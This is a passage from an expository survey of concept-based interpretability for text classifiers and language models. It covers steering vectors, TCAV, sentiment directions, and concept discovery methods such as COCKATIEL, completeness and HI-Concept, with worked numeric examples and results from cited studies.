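When steering works, it is better evidence than an accurate probe, because the later layers must respond to the change. But many directions can produce the same effect. With the read-out weights (4, −3), a step of 1 along (1, 0) raises the classifier's score by 4, and so does a step of 1.33 along (0, −1), which is at right angles to the first. Similarly, in Braun's experiments, vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the kinds of prompt worked about equally well on average, so it would be hard to call any one of those vectors *the* model's representation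 of the behaviour.

Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction will change the model's output, so a random vector of the same length is a useful control. Even if the concept vector changes sentiment more than the control does, the cause may be a confound. If the positive examples come from reviews of comedies, for instance, the vector could push the model towards jokes, which a sentiment classifier would probably label as positive.

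A successful push does not show that the model relies on this direction when it processes ordinary text, because the push can produce activations that no real text would. A more direct test is to remove the direction and see whether accuracy falls. A push can also fail because it was applied in the wrong place, even though the model represents the concept. Someone who had tried to steer fears from the closing marker, for example, would have wrongly concluded that the model represents hardly any of them.

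### Steering as an audit

If a prediction shouldn't depend on a concept, one can steer along the concept's vector and check that the prediction stays the same. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, adapt Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure for this check. They first remove each text's existing component along the vector, so that every text starts from the same neutral point. Then they add the vector at eleven strengths from −1 to 1, fit a straight line to the outputs, and take its slope as the model's sensitivity to the concept.

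An auditor can require the slope to be close to zero for some concepts and clearly different from zero for others. A review classifier, for example, should depend on praise but not on the reviewer's gender. For a linear read-out, the slope is zero when the concept vector is at right angles to the read-out weights, as in the example with (4, −3). A zero slope was a problem in that example, but it is the result the auditor wants for gender.

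In one experiment, language models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Cyberey and colleagues compared steering along a gender vector with two ways of editing the text: stating the applicant's gender and adding a first name. The figures are in percentage points of predicted bad credit, and a negative figure means that women got the better ratings:

| Model | Stated gender | Names given almost only to one sex | Steering |
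|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have judged Llama-3.1-8B nearly neutral. The results with names suggest that steering had found a real dependence on gender, and they match the direction of the steering results for all four models.

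The sizes are harder to compare because the slope depends on the length of one unit of the vector, which the researchers set using other texts. The effect of the names also shrinks quickly, to −1.26 for Llama-3.1-8B once the test includes names for which up to about 10% of bearers are of the other sex.

Steering had little effect on the rest of the decision. The share of variation in ratings due to credit history, employment and other major factors changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers added names.

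A second experiment had models convict or acquit a defendant based on a single quotation. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, steering towards "black" raised convictions by 19.7 points with a vector made from dialect samples, but only by 4.6 points with one made from texts about racial identity. When the prompt instead described the speaker as black or white, convictions were 14.7 points lower for black speakers than for white speakers.

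Cyberey and colleagues see the conflicting results of text edits as a weakness of text-only audits. But the model may actually react differently to a dialect than to the word "black". If so, the result of a steering audit depends on which examples the auditor used to define race, and a vector made from dialect samples can miss how the model treats people whose race is stated in the text.

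## How a hand-picked concept can miss what the network represents

Most of the results so far rest on an assumption that Nejadgholi and colleagues put in a footnote to their sentiment study, that the human concept and the learned feature are "closely aligned". This can go wrong in four ways:

- The network has no such feature, but the examples produce a vector anyway.
- The vector mixes several features.
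- One human concept is several features inside the network.
- The feature that matters was never on the analyst's list.

### Vectors for features that may not exist

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model only on Amazon product reviews and then used its activations to classify Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using thousands of times more labels raised it by only slightly more than one percentage point. They suspect the model was insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews don't discuss. An analyst could still collect sentences about friendly waiters and compute a "hospitality" vector for this model. That vector would probably represent praise in general, and so get a high score for the positive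 class.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found something similar in a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They trained probes to separate medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, from random images. On new images the probes were right only 50 to 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Yet irregular structures had high TCAV scores for cancer, as a doctor would expect, and the scores were much like those from more accurate vectors. Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither set of scores. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents its concept.

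Researchers can just as easily conclude too quickly that a feature is missing. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one short story for each of nine emotion classes, had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, and averaged the activations for each class. They took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Qwen3-4B, this direction ranked favourable film-review sentences above unfavourable ones 83% of the time, about as often as a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

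In three older small models, Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM, the direction didn't detectably match a behavioural measure of valence. The calculation still produced a direction, as it would for any nine averages. But Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues had already used made-up film reviews to find a working sentiment direction in two Pythia models, possibly larger ones (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023), so the stories may have been the problem.

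### Vectors that mix several features

To study mixed vectors, Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and controlled which properties occurred together. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When all red shapes were triangles, the vectors became slightly similar. When red and triangle occurred only together, the vectors were almost the same.

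In the pictures where all red shapes were triangles, "red" therefore got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't using colour. But a network could use red as an extra clue without making any mistakes, because every red shape in these pictures was a triangle.

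If good food and good service tend to occur in the same reviews, a vector for "good service" would partly represent good food, and a high score could come from either.

The clearest evidence for text comes from Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), who studied two small Qwen2.5 models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They computed vectors for eight emotions and subtracted the average of the four negative ones (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from the average of the four positive ones (joy, love, excitement and gratitude). The result was less similar than one would expect to an ordinary difference-in-means vector for positive and negative texts, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.23, depending on the model and the texts.

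The cause was a component that has little to do with emotion. At the layers Khan and colleagues used, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts. If the emotional texts differ even slightly along such a direction, that difference can outweigh all the others. Suppose the emotion-based vector is (10, 1), where the first number is this common variation and the second is sentiment. Its cosine similarity to a pure sentiment direction, (0, 1), is 0.10. Setting the first number to 0 raises the similarity to 1. When they removed the common direction, the measured similarities rose to between 0.55 and 0.72.

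They also steered the models with both versions. These are the effects on the larger model for tweets, measured as the change in the log-probability of answering "positive" minus that of answering "negative":

| Vector added | Change |
|---|---|
| Emotion-based vector | 0.28 |
| Strongest of 50 random vectors | 0.59 |
| Emotion-based vector without the common direction | 1.21 |
| Difference in means of positive and negative tweets | 1.31 |

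The original vector did worse than the best random one, even though it came from thousands of correctly labelled texts. A probe wouldn't have revealed the problem. Probes that used the eight emotion scores were about equally accurate with and without the common direction, probably because a probe can learn weights that cancel that direction.

### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

Radford and colleagues found a seemingly ideal case, in which a human concept, sentiment, matched a single activation. Their model had 4,096 units and was trained only to predict the next byte of a review, which is usually one character. When they trained a classifier on these units with a penalty that favours using few of them, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at a high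 or low value while the model wrote made its reviews favourable or unfavourable, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained praise.

They concluded that this one number contained almost all of the model's information about sentiment, but the accuracies show only that the other units add little once you have the sentiment neuron. The other units could still contain the same information in a more scattered form. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that they do. Removing the sentiment neuron barely reduced a classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it, and 100 randomly chosen neurons worked better than the sentiment neuron.

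Tigges and colleagues then looked for a direction instead of a neuron, in transformers from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Their examples followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it," with both words positive or both negative. They used five methods to find the direction, and the resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. The directions from the probe and the difference in means were the most similar, so the drift that Pahde and colleagues found in image networks hardly occurred with such uniform sentences.

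To test whether the model uses the direction, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activations that lies along it. They counted how often the model's answer changed from positive to negative or the reverse. The results at the best layer of a Pythia model were:

| Direction | Template reviews | Phrases from real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the answer as much as possible | 100% | 53.5% |
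| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

All of these directions came from the template. The usual kinds of concept vector clearly captured something the model uses, but on real reviews they changed only about one answer in six. Most of what determined those answers apparently lay outside these directions, or in a direction that the template examples only approximated.

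### Sentiment stored at commas

The same study found that the model gathers sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own. In stories containing phrases such as "John hates parties", later parts of the network attended most to the comma after the phrase. Tigges and colleagues found that changing the sentiment at the words before the commas, but not at the commas, cut the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, while changing it only at the commas cut that preference by 37%. When they inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement, the full stops ending the statements mattered 15% more than the statements themselves.

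They then tested this on Stanford treebank reviews that contained a comma and that a larger Pythia model had classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Guessing gives 50%, so the full removal eliminated about three quarters of the model's accuracy above chance, and removal at the commas alone caused nearly half as large a loss. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

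In such a model, commas serve roughly the same purpose as the [CLS] token in a BERT-type classifier. Someone who takes a concept vector only from adjectives, and measures sensitivity only there, would therefore miss a large part of how the model handles sentiment.

Khan and colleagues' later experiments suggest that the random control was too lenient. When they removed the space spanned by the eight emotion vectors from one layer of the larger Qwen model, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.7 points, compared with 0.5 for a random space of the same dimension. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations about 23 times as much as removing the random one. When the changes were equal in size, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points more than removing random directions. On film-review sentences the extra loss was 0.6 points, which wasn't significant after correction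 for multiple tests.

This comparison is strict because matching the sizes meant removing only part of the emotion space. It covers only one layer and a space defined by emotions, so it doesn't refute the 38-point loss in Pythia, but it suggests that some of that loss may have come from the size of the change.

### One concept, several features

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only what several more specific ones have in common. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They had GPT-4o write both a good-outcome and a bad-outcome version of 221 events, in four tones (such as formal and casual) and for four audiences (such as specialists and children). For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for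 the good one.

On new events, the average of these differences had a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the direction from the training events, which confirmed the earlier finding. For an individual pair, though, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

These figures are compatible because averaging cancels what the pairs don't share. Suppose the difference is (1, 2) for a formal pair and (1, −2) for a casual one. Their average, (1, 0), is exactly the shared direction, but it accounts for only 1/5 of the squared length of either difference.

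The remainder could be used to identify the tone or audience of new pairs better than chance, so it wasn't just noise. Adding tone components from outside the shared direction to Llama's activations changed the tone of its sentences while keeping the requested sentiment in 150 of 152 cases. The remainder isn't necessarily all tone and audience, since two texts also differ in wording. A single sentiment vector seems adequate for sentiment on average, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes a particular favourable text from its unfavourable counterpart.

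Tětková and colleagues compared broad concepts with narrower ones, using both text and images. For text, they computed vectors for sport, fruit, motor vehicles and 101 of their sub-concepts, such as cycling and apples, and averaged the cosine similarities within and between the three groups:

| Model | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicles | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
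| BERT | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

They also drew three sub-concepts at a time, two from the same group, and checked which two vectors were closest. The same-group pair was closest about 92% of the time for fruit and 63% for sport, while unrelated pairs were closest about 10% of the time. They interpret this as alignment between the models and human categories.

The order is what a person would expect, but a cosine similarity of 0.33 is an angle of about 70 degrees. A vector for "sport" is a poor substitute for one for "cycling", and the team suggests that "sport" does worst because it is so broad. None of the concepts was sentiment, but "negative" is also broad. It covers boredom, anger and disappointment, so an analyst interested in complaints of boredom would do better to collect examples of those complaints.

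### Is sentiment curved?

If sentiment were a single straight scale, neutral texts would lie between the negative and the positive ones. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested this on three collections with human ratings on a continuous scale:

- EmoBank: 10,062 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides.
- Facebook: 2,895 status updates.
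- Fiction4: 6,300 sentences and lines from Sylvia Plath's poems, Hemingway's prose, Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns from as early as 1798.

They used an embedding model, a relative of BERT that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Texts at least one standard deviation above the average rating counted as positive, those equally far below as negative, and the rest as neutral. A difference-in-means vector from negative to positive then gave every sentence a score. The table has the rank correlations between these scores and the human ratings:

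| Tested on | Vector from Fiction4 | Vector from EmoBank | Vector from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Changing the source lowered the figure by at most 0.04. A vector made partly from nineteenth-century hymns worked almost as well on Facebook posts as one made from Facebook posts, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on the vocabulary of one genre. The figures on the diagonal come from testing each vector on the same sentences used to build it, but testing on held-out sentences hardly changed them.

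To examine the shape, the researchers also computed vectors from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive, alongside the one from negative to positive. The averages of the three groups formed a triangle, whereas on a straight scale all three vectors would point the same way. The sentences in Fiction4 formed a curve that the researchers compare to a banana. They also report that the negative-to-positive vector resembled each of the other two more than those resembled each other, but this is true of any triangle, so it isn't evidence of anything in particular.

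Two straight features could also produce the triangle. Suppose the network has one feature for how favourable a text is and another for how emotional it is. Positive texts might average (1, 1), negative ones (−1, 1) and neutral ones (0, 0), which puts the neutral average off the line between the other two. Tigges and colleagues found a separate direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence of curvature, reporting nonlinear structure that fits psychological models of emotion. In either case, a vector from neutral to positive texts partly represents the difference between neutral and emotional writing.

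### Different layers, different vectors

Nicolson and colleagues proved that a step along a concept vector at one layer can have the same effect as a step along another vector at a later layer, for every input, only if the calculation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. Most layers aren't like this. For example, if the calculation squares the activation, adding 1 to an activation of 1 raises the result by 3, but adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises it by 5, so no fixed step at the later layer matches both.

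The scores can therefore disagree between layers. In a network for generated pictures, the concept "cross" scored high for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and low at the next, although probes recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Most scores did not conflict in this way. Nicolson and colleagues rated agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for complete agreement. The average rating was 0.84 for generated pictures and 0.87 for photographs, but 23% of the ratings for generated pictures and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower.

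These experiments all used images. Tigges and colleagues give an example from text, in which the later layers of the smallest GPT-2 take negation into account. The word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" is on the negative side of the sentiment direction in the early layers and on the positive side by the tenth. In 27 examples of negation, between 78% and 100% of such words changed sides, depending on how the team found the direction.

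### Features nobody listed

A TCAV test does not show whether the list of concepts is incomplete. If Nejadgholi and colleagues had tested only levels of sentiment, the zeros for positive adjectives would have suggested that there was no problem. They found the classifier's reaction to praise of gay people only because they added the names of groups.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest how much a reasonable list of concepts can leave out. On film-review sentences, probes that used only the eight emotion scores were 82% and 79% accurate for the two models, compared with 89% and 91% for probes that used all the activations. For tweets, the gap was only about 3 points. One likely reason for the larger gap on film reviews is that critics often judge a film without expressing an emotion, as when they call a plot derivative. The probes show only what information is available in the activations,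 and the models may not use all of it.

The missing feature can be a sentence's position in the text rather than a topic or an emotion. Radford and colleagues suspected that their model, which read one byte at a time, gave the most weight to the last few sentences of a long review. A vector for acting, music or positive adjectives would not reveal this, but moving a sentence to the end of the review and running the classifier again might.

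### Why choose concepts by hand?

A person who names a concept in advance is testing a hypothesis that can be proved wrong. Nejadgholi and colleagues expected negative sentiment to be an important sign of toxicity, but thought it might not distinguish threats. The scores for very negative adjectives matched these expectations, since they were high for toxicity and almost 0 for threats. A person who names a concept only after seeing the results can more easily find an interpretation that fits.

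People sometimes need to test for a concept whether or not the network has a single feature for it. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite a survey about predicting whether offenders will reoffend, in which people generally thought it fair to use a person's own criminal record but unfair to use the family's. An auditor has to test whether a model uses the family's record. Likewise, a restaurant owner may want to know whether a rating depends on the food.

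As in a steering audit, a null result is useful whether or not the prediction should depend on the concept. But a faulty vector can also produce a null result, so the analyst should first check that the vector separates new examples of the concept from other examples, and that the same test detects an effect for a concept known to matter. In the toxicity study, that known concept was swear words. Their high scores show that the test could detect an influence on the toxicity label, which makes the zero scores for positive adjectives more believable.

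Starting from a known concept also takes little data and effort. Tigges and colleagues found one of their sentiment directions using just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, and its extreme values still made sense on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. They contrast this with methods that extract many features, each of which researchers must then interpret.

### Checking a vector before using it

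Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by their similarity to a vector and looked at the top of the list. Tigges and colleagues tested text more thoroughly. They divided the whole range of values into 20 equal intervals, drew 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label each token in context as positive, neutral or negative. Tokens at one end were mostly positive, those at the other end were mostly negative, and those in the middle were mostly neutral. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens, the labels matched the difference-in-means vector 80% of the time and the probe 89% of the time. Including the middle of the range matters because a vector whose extremes fit the concept can still respond to something else in ordinary text.

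Held-out examples are most useful when they differ from the originals in a way the analyst has chosen. Tigges and colleagues built their direction from adjectives and tested it on prompts with adjectives and verbs they hadn't used to build it. Lyngbaek and colleagues changed the genre, the century and sometimes the language. New sentences from the same template would be a much easier test because they would share any confound with the originals.

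It also helps to predict the scores of control concepts before running the test, including at least one that should have no effect and one that should have a large effect. The control for removing a direction is the same as for steering, a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts. In their skin-cancer test, they replaced the random contrast images with images that lacked the feature. The vectors for "regular" and "irregular" versions of the same feature were then often each other's closest match, probably because they shared a contrast set. Using reviews that don't mention food as the contrast set could likewise make the vectors for "good food" and "bad food" similar. If they are very similar, they mostly represent the mention of food, and their TCAV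 scores can't show whether food quality affects the rating.

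## Concepts extracted from the network compared with concepts chosen by hand

For every concept so far, a person started with an idea and found texts to illustrate it. A discovered concept starts from the activations instead. An algorithm looks for directions that recur across many texts, and a person then reads the texts in which each direction is strongest and names it.

### Breaking film reviews into parts

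In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB. They took reviews that the classifier had put in one class, cut them into excerpts, and recorded each excerpt's activations near the output. An excerpt could be a whole review or a sentence of at least six words, because they thought one or two words alone were too vague to explain anything.

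They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of a few shared directions:

activations ≈ u₁ × concept 1 + u₂ × concept 2 + …

The algorithm chooses the directions and the strengths, u, that give the smallest squared error, and none of these numbers may be negative. If concept 1 is (2, 0, 1) and concept 2 is (0, 3, 1), an excerpt with the activations (4, 3, 3) has a strength of 2 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2. Because no number is negative, concepts add together and never cancel one another. The activations can't be negative either, so the team added a step to the classifier's final part that turns negative numbers into zeros.

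To find out which concepts matter, they multiply the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the classifier. Each concept gets a total Sobol index:

index = average variance of the output when only this concept's strength varies / total variance of the output

If the output is 2m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the first concept contributes four times as much variance as the second, so their Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2. A Sobol index measures the size of a concept's effect regardless of its sign, whereas a TCAV score depends only on the sign.

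The last step is naming. The program blanks out one word at a time and measures how much each concept's strength falls. The team looked at the words that mattered most and made up a name. Of the 20 concepts, three stood out for each class:

- positive: "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie", and good comedy or family film
- negative: "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie"

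These concepts are kinds of verdict, more specific than Captum's "positive adjectives", and none is about acting or music, the concepts in LIT's tutorial. An LSTM trained on the same reviews had one important concept per class, consisting mostly of positive or negative language, which is closer to Captum's idea. Jourdan and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM represents reviews more simply. That is plausible, but they extracted only 5 concepts from the LSTM, which may explain some of the difference.

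Removing concepts from RoBERTa in order of importance lowered its output faster than removing them in random order. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the ranking already reflects how the output responds when concepts are weakened.

Beer reviews provided a more independent test. The classifier was trained only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, but people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews. For each aspect, the team picked the discovered concept that best matched the marked passages. The F1 scores were 69 for appearance, 48 for taste, 38 for aroma and 32 for palate. The average was 47, against 41 for the best competing method, a self-explaining network.

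The classifier seems to have learned something like "appearance" without being trained to. The evidence for palate is much weaker, since about three quarters of the text that its concept picked out was about something else. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the team chose the best of 20 concepts using the same reviews it used for scoring.

### How much of the classifier a set of concepts covers

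Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, later helped develop a measure of how much of a network's predictions a set of concepts explains, which TCAV does not measure. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still explain very little of a network's predictions. For example, vectors for ten near-synonyms of "superb" might each score 1 but would point in almost the same direction.

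Their measure, completeness, is the share of the classifier's accuracy above chance that one can recover from the concepts alone:

completeness = (best accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full classifier − chance)

Completeness is the share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy that remains when it predicts from the concepts alone. Computing it starts with dividing a text into short parts and taking the dot product of each part's activations with every concept vector, with small values set to zero. A small extra network learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the original classifier's remaining layers use them to make the prediction. If the full classifier is 90% accurate, chance is 50% and predictions from the concepts are 82% accurate, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.8.

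TCAV can also miss a concept that is essential. Suppose a review is unfavourable if it has negative wording (n = 1) or a negation (g = 1), but not both, so "dull" and "not good" are bad signs and "not dull" is a good one. The score for "unfavourable" is then:

score = n + g − 2ng

The gradient for negative wording is 1 − 2g, which is 1 without a negation and −1 with one. If half the reviews contain a negation, negative wording gets a TCAV score of 0.5, exactly what a meaningless concept should get. If the two also occur independently and each appears in half the reviews, either one alone has a completeness of 0, and together they have a completeness of 1. (Yeh and colleagues give a version of this example with any number of concepts.)

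The completeness formula also works for hand-picked concepts. For example, Khan and colleagues' eight emotion scores have a completeness of about 0.82 and 0.71 in their two models on film-review sentences, assuming chance is 50%. These figures are rough because the researchers trained new probes instead of using a classifier's own layers.

Yeh and colleagues also search for vectors that maximize completeness. Two more terms in the training objective keep each vector close to actual pieces of text and different from the other vectors. They first tested this on pictures whose labels were determined by exactly five shapes. People identified all five shapes from the discovered concepts, compared with an average of 2.75 to 3.9 shapes from concepts found by older extraction methods.

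For text, they used a small convolutional network that was 90% accurate on IMDB, and treated every ten consecutive words of a review as a part. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, recovering about 88.8% accuracy. To test the concepts, the team added five typical phrases for each one to the end of every test review. Before the additions, the average prediction was 0.516, with higher numbers being more favourable.

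| Concept | Frequent words in the closest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, see, love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

ConceptSHAP, which did badly at predicting the effects of edits to restaurant reviews, was originally designed to divide completeness among the concepts. Each concept's share is the average amount by which adding it raises completeness, over every order of adding the concepts. If two concepts have completeness 0.6 and 0.5 alone and 0.8 together, the first gets (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 and the second gets (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The shares should add up to the completeness of the whole set, but in the table they add up to 0.90 instead of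 0.97.

Concept 4 is nearly the same as Captum's hand-picked "positive adjectives", so that was a reasonable choice. Concept 2 is more interesting because few people would have thought of it. It consists largely of short words like "not", "too" and "even", and it also includes the numbers 1 and 2, which reviewers give as ratings. A lexicon of adjectives would include none of these. Concept 2's phrases change the prediction less than concept 1's, but its ConceptSHAP value is larger. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses.

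A completeness of 0.97 is easier to reach than it may seem, though. The four concepts get a score for every part of the review, so the extra network receives far more than four numbers as input. High completeness is also easier to reach when a classifier has only two classes. If the read-out is linear, the direction from "unfavourable" to "favourable" already determines the prediction. Without the step that removes small values, that direction alone would have a completeness of about 1, even though it doesn't show what the classifier bases its prediction on.

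### Concepts whose removal makes a difference

A set of concepts can be complete and still include some that the classifier doesn't need. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "hot mess". An algorithm might extract "weather" as a concept for bad reviews because "hot" often comes with "mess", even though removing that concept would leave the prediction unchanged.

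HI-Concept extends Yeh and colleagues' method. It first learns concepts from which it can rebuild the activations and reproduce the predictions. Halfway through training, it starts setting randomly chosen concepts to zero and rewards those whose removal changes the prediction a lot. After training, it discards concepts with almost no effect.

The researchers compared it with several methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Each method got ten concepts. For IMDB, some of the results were:

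| Classifier | Method | Predictions reproduced | Average change after removing one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PCA | 96.7% | 0.02 points |
| BERT | Yeh and colleagues | 95.8% | 0.06 points |
| BERT | HI-Concept | 93.0% | 8.99 points |
| Llama 7B | PCA | 95.2% | 0.03 points |
| Llama 7B | Yeh and colleagues | 18.8% | 1.60 points |
| Llama 7B | HI-Concept | 87.9% | 28.69 points |
| T5 | PCA | 98.9% | 0.02 points |
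| T5 | Yeh and colleagues | 0.0% | 20.21 points |
| T5 | HI-Concept | 99.5% | 62.47 points |

HI-Concept does far better in the last column, but that column measures nearly the same thing that its training rewards. The column also doesn't distinguish improvements from declines. For T5, the earlier method reproduced none of the predictions, so the 20-point change from removing one of its concepts must have been an improvement.

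Zhao and colleagues treat a small change in the prediction after a concept is removed as a sign that the concept merely accompanies the prediction. But the change could also be small because two directions both carry the sentiment, so that removing one leaves the other, even if the classifier uses both. Donnelly and Roegiest found something like this when they removed the sentiment neuron and accuracy barely fell. A method that makes every concept indispensable may therefore make the network seem less redundant than it is.

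The team also tested whether the concepts help people predict a classifier's output, using news articles instead of film reviews. Four doctoral students guessed which topic a BERT classifier would choose. They were right 72.5% of the time without help, 68.5% with concepts from the earlier method and 80.5% with HI-Concept. Each student judged 50 articles without help, so a gain of eight points is equivalent to 16 answers out of 200. The result is promising, but four people are too few to show reliably that the concepts help.

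### Training a classifier to have concepts people understand

The methods above explain a classifier that already exists. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a new classifier, ECO-Concept, designed so that its concepts are easy to describe. RoBERTa processes the text, and the classifier divides each token among 20 learned concepts. It then adds up each concept's share across the text and predicts the class from those 20 totals alone.

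Language models then check the concepts during training. GPT-4o reads the ten strongest examples of a concept and either describes it in at most ten words or answers "No relation found". GPT-4o-mini gets only the description and marks the tokens in other examples that fit it. The training penalises the difference:

penalty = importance of the concept × average squared difference between its attention and the marks

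If GPT-4o finds no meaning, the researchers set all the marks to zero, which pushes the classifier to stop using that concept.

Accuracy didn't suffer. On IMDB it was 93.7%, the same as for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, and on CEBaB's five star ratings it was 69.7% compared with 68.2%. For the film reviews, the researchers measured how many of the 20 concepts had a clear meaning, again with the help of a language model. They also showed people four highlighted examples and asked which one didn't belong:

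| Method | Concepts with a clear meaning | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 65% | 90% |
| COCKATIEL | 35% | 83% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 40% | 63% |

The first column favours ECO-Concept because language models had already helped to train it. With human judges, its lead over COCKATIEL shrinks to seven points. Three people judged each of the 20 concepts, so the difference is four answers out of 60. Even after this training, 7 of ECO-Concept's 20 concepts for film reviews had no clear meaning.

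Three methods gave different concepts for the same beer review, which calls the beer "Sickeningly sweet" and tells people to avoid it. ECO-Concept's top three were excessive sweetness, unpleasant taste and clear beer colour. COCKATIEL's were positive sentiment phrases, sweet and malty flavours, and a third for which no relation was found. The method by Yeh and colleagues gave "Beer taste", "Nice and sweet" and a third with no meaning.

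ECO-Concept's list is the most useful of the three for a reader. But it describes a classifier that Sun and colleagues built to be easy to describe, so an auditor can't use the method to find out what someone else's classifier has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

COCKATIEL looks for about 20 concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands, but its training favours having only a few active at once. The usual reason for training one is that single neurons often respond to unrelated things. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and reuses each neuron for several concepts. The autoencoder tries to separate them again. It calculates a strength for each direction in its dictionary and then rebuilds the activations, x:

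strength i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

rebuilt activations = constant + sum of (strength i × direction i)

Training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and the directions to keep this quantity small:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of (strength i × length of direction i)

The second part penalizes the total strength with which the dictionary's directions are used, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the activations are (3, 3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), which all have a length of about 1. The first two directions can rebuild the activations with a total strength of 3 + 3 = 6. The third can do it alone with a strength of about 4.2, so it gets a smaller penalty. If many texts have activations like (3, 3), the autoencoder will tend to learn that diagonal direction as one concept.

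In the Turin master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, Marmello (2025) tried both TCAV and autoencoders on the same two RoBERTa-type classifiers. One recognises programming languages with over 99.9% accuracy, and the other sorts web traffic by type of attack and does poorly on new data.

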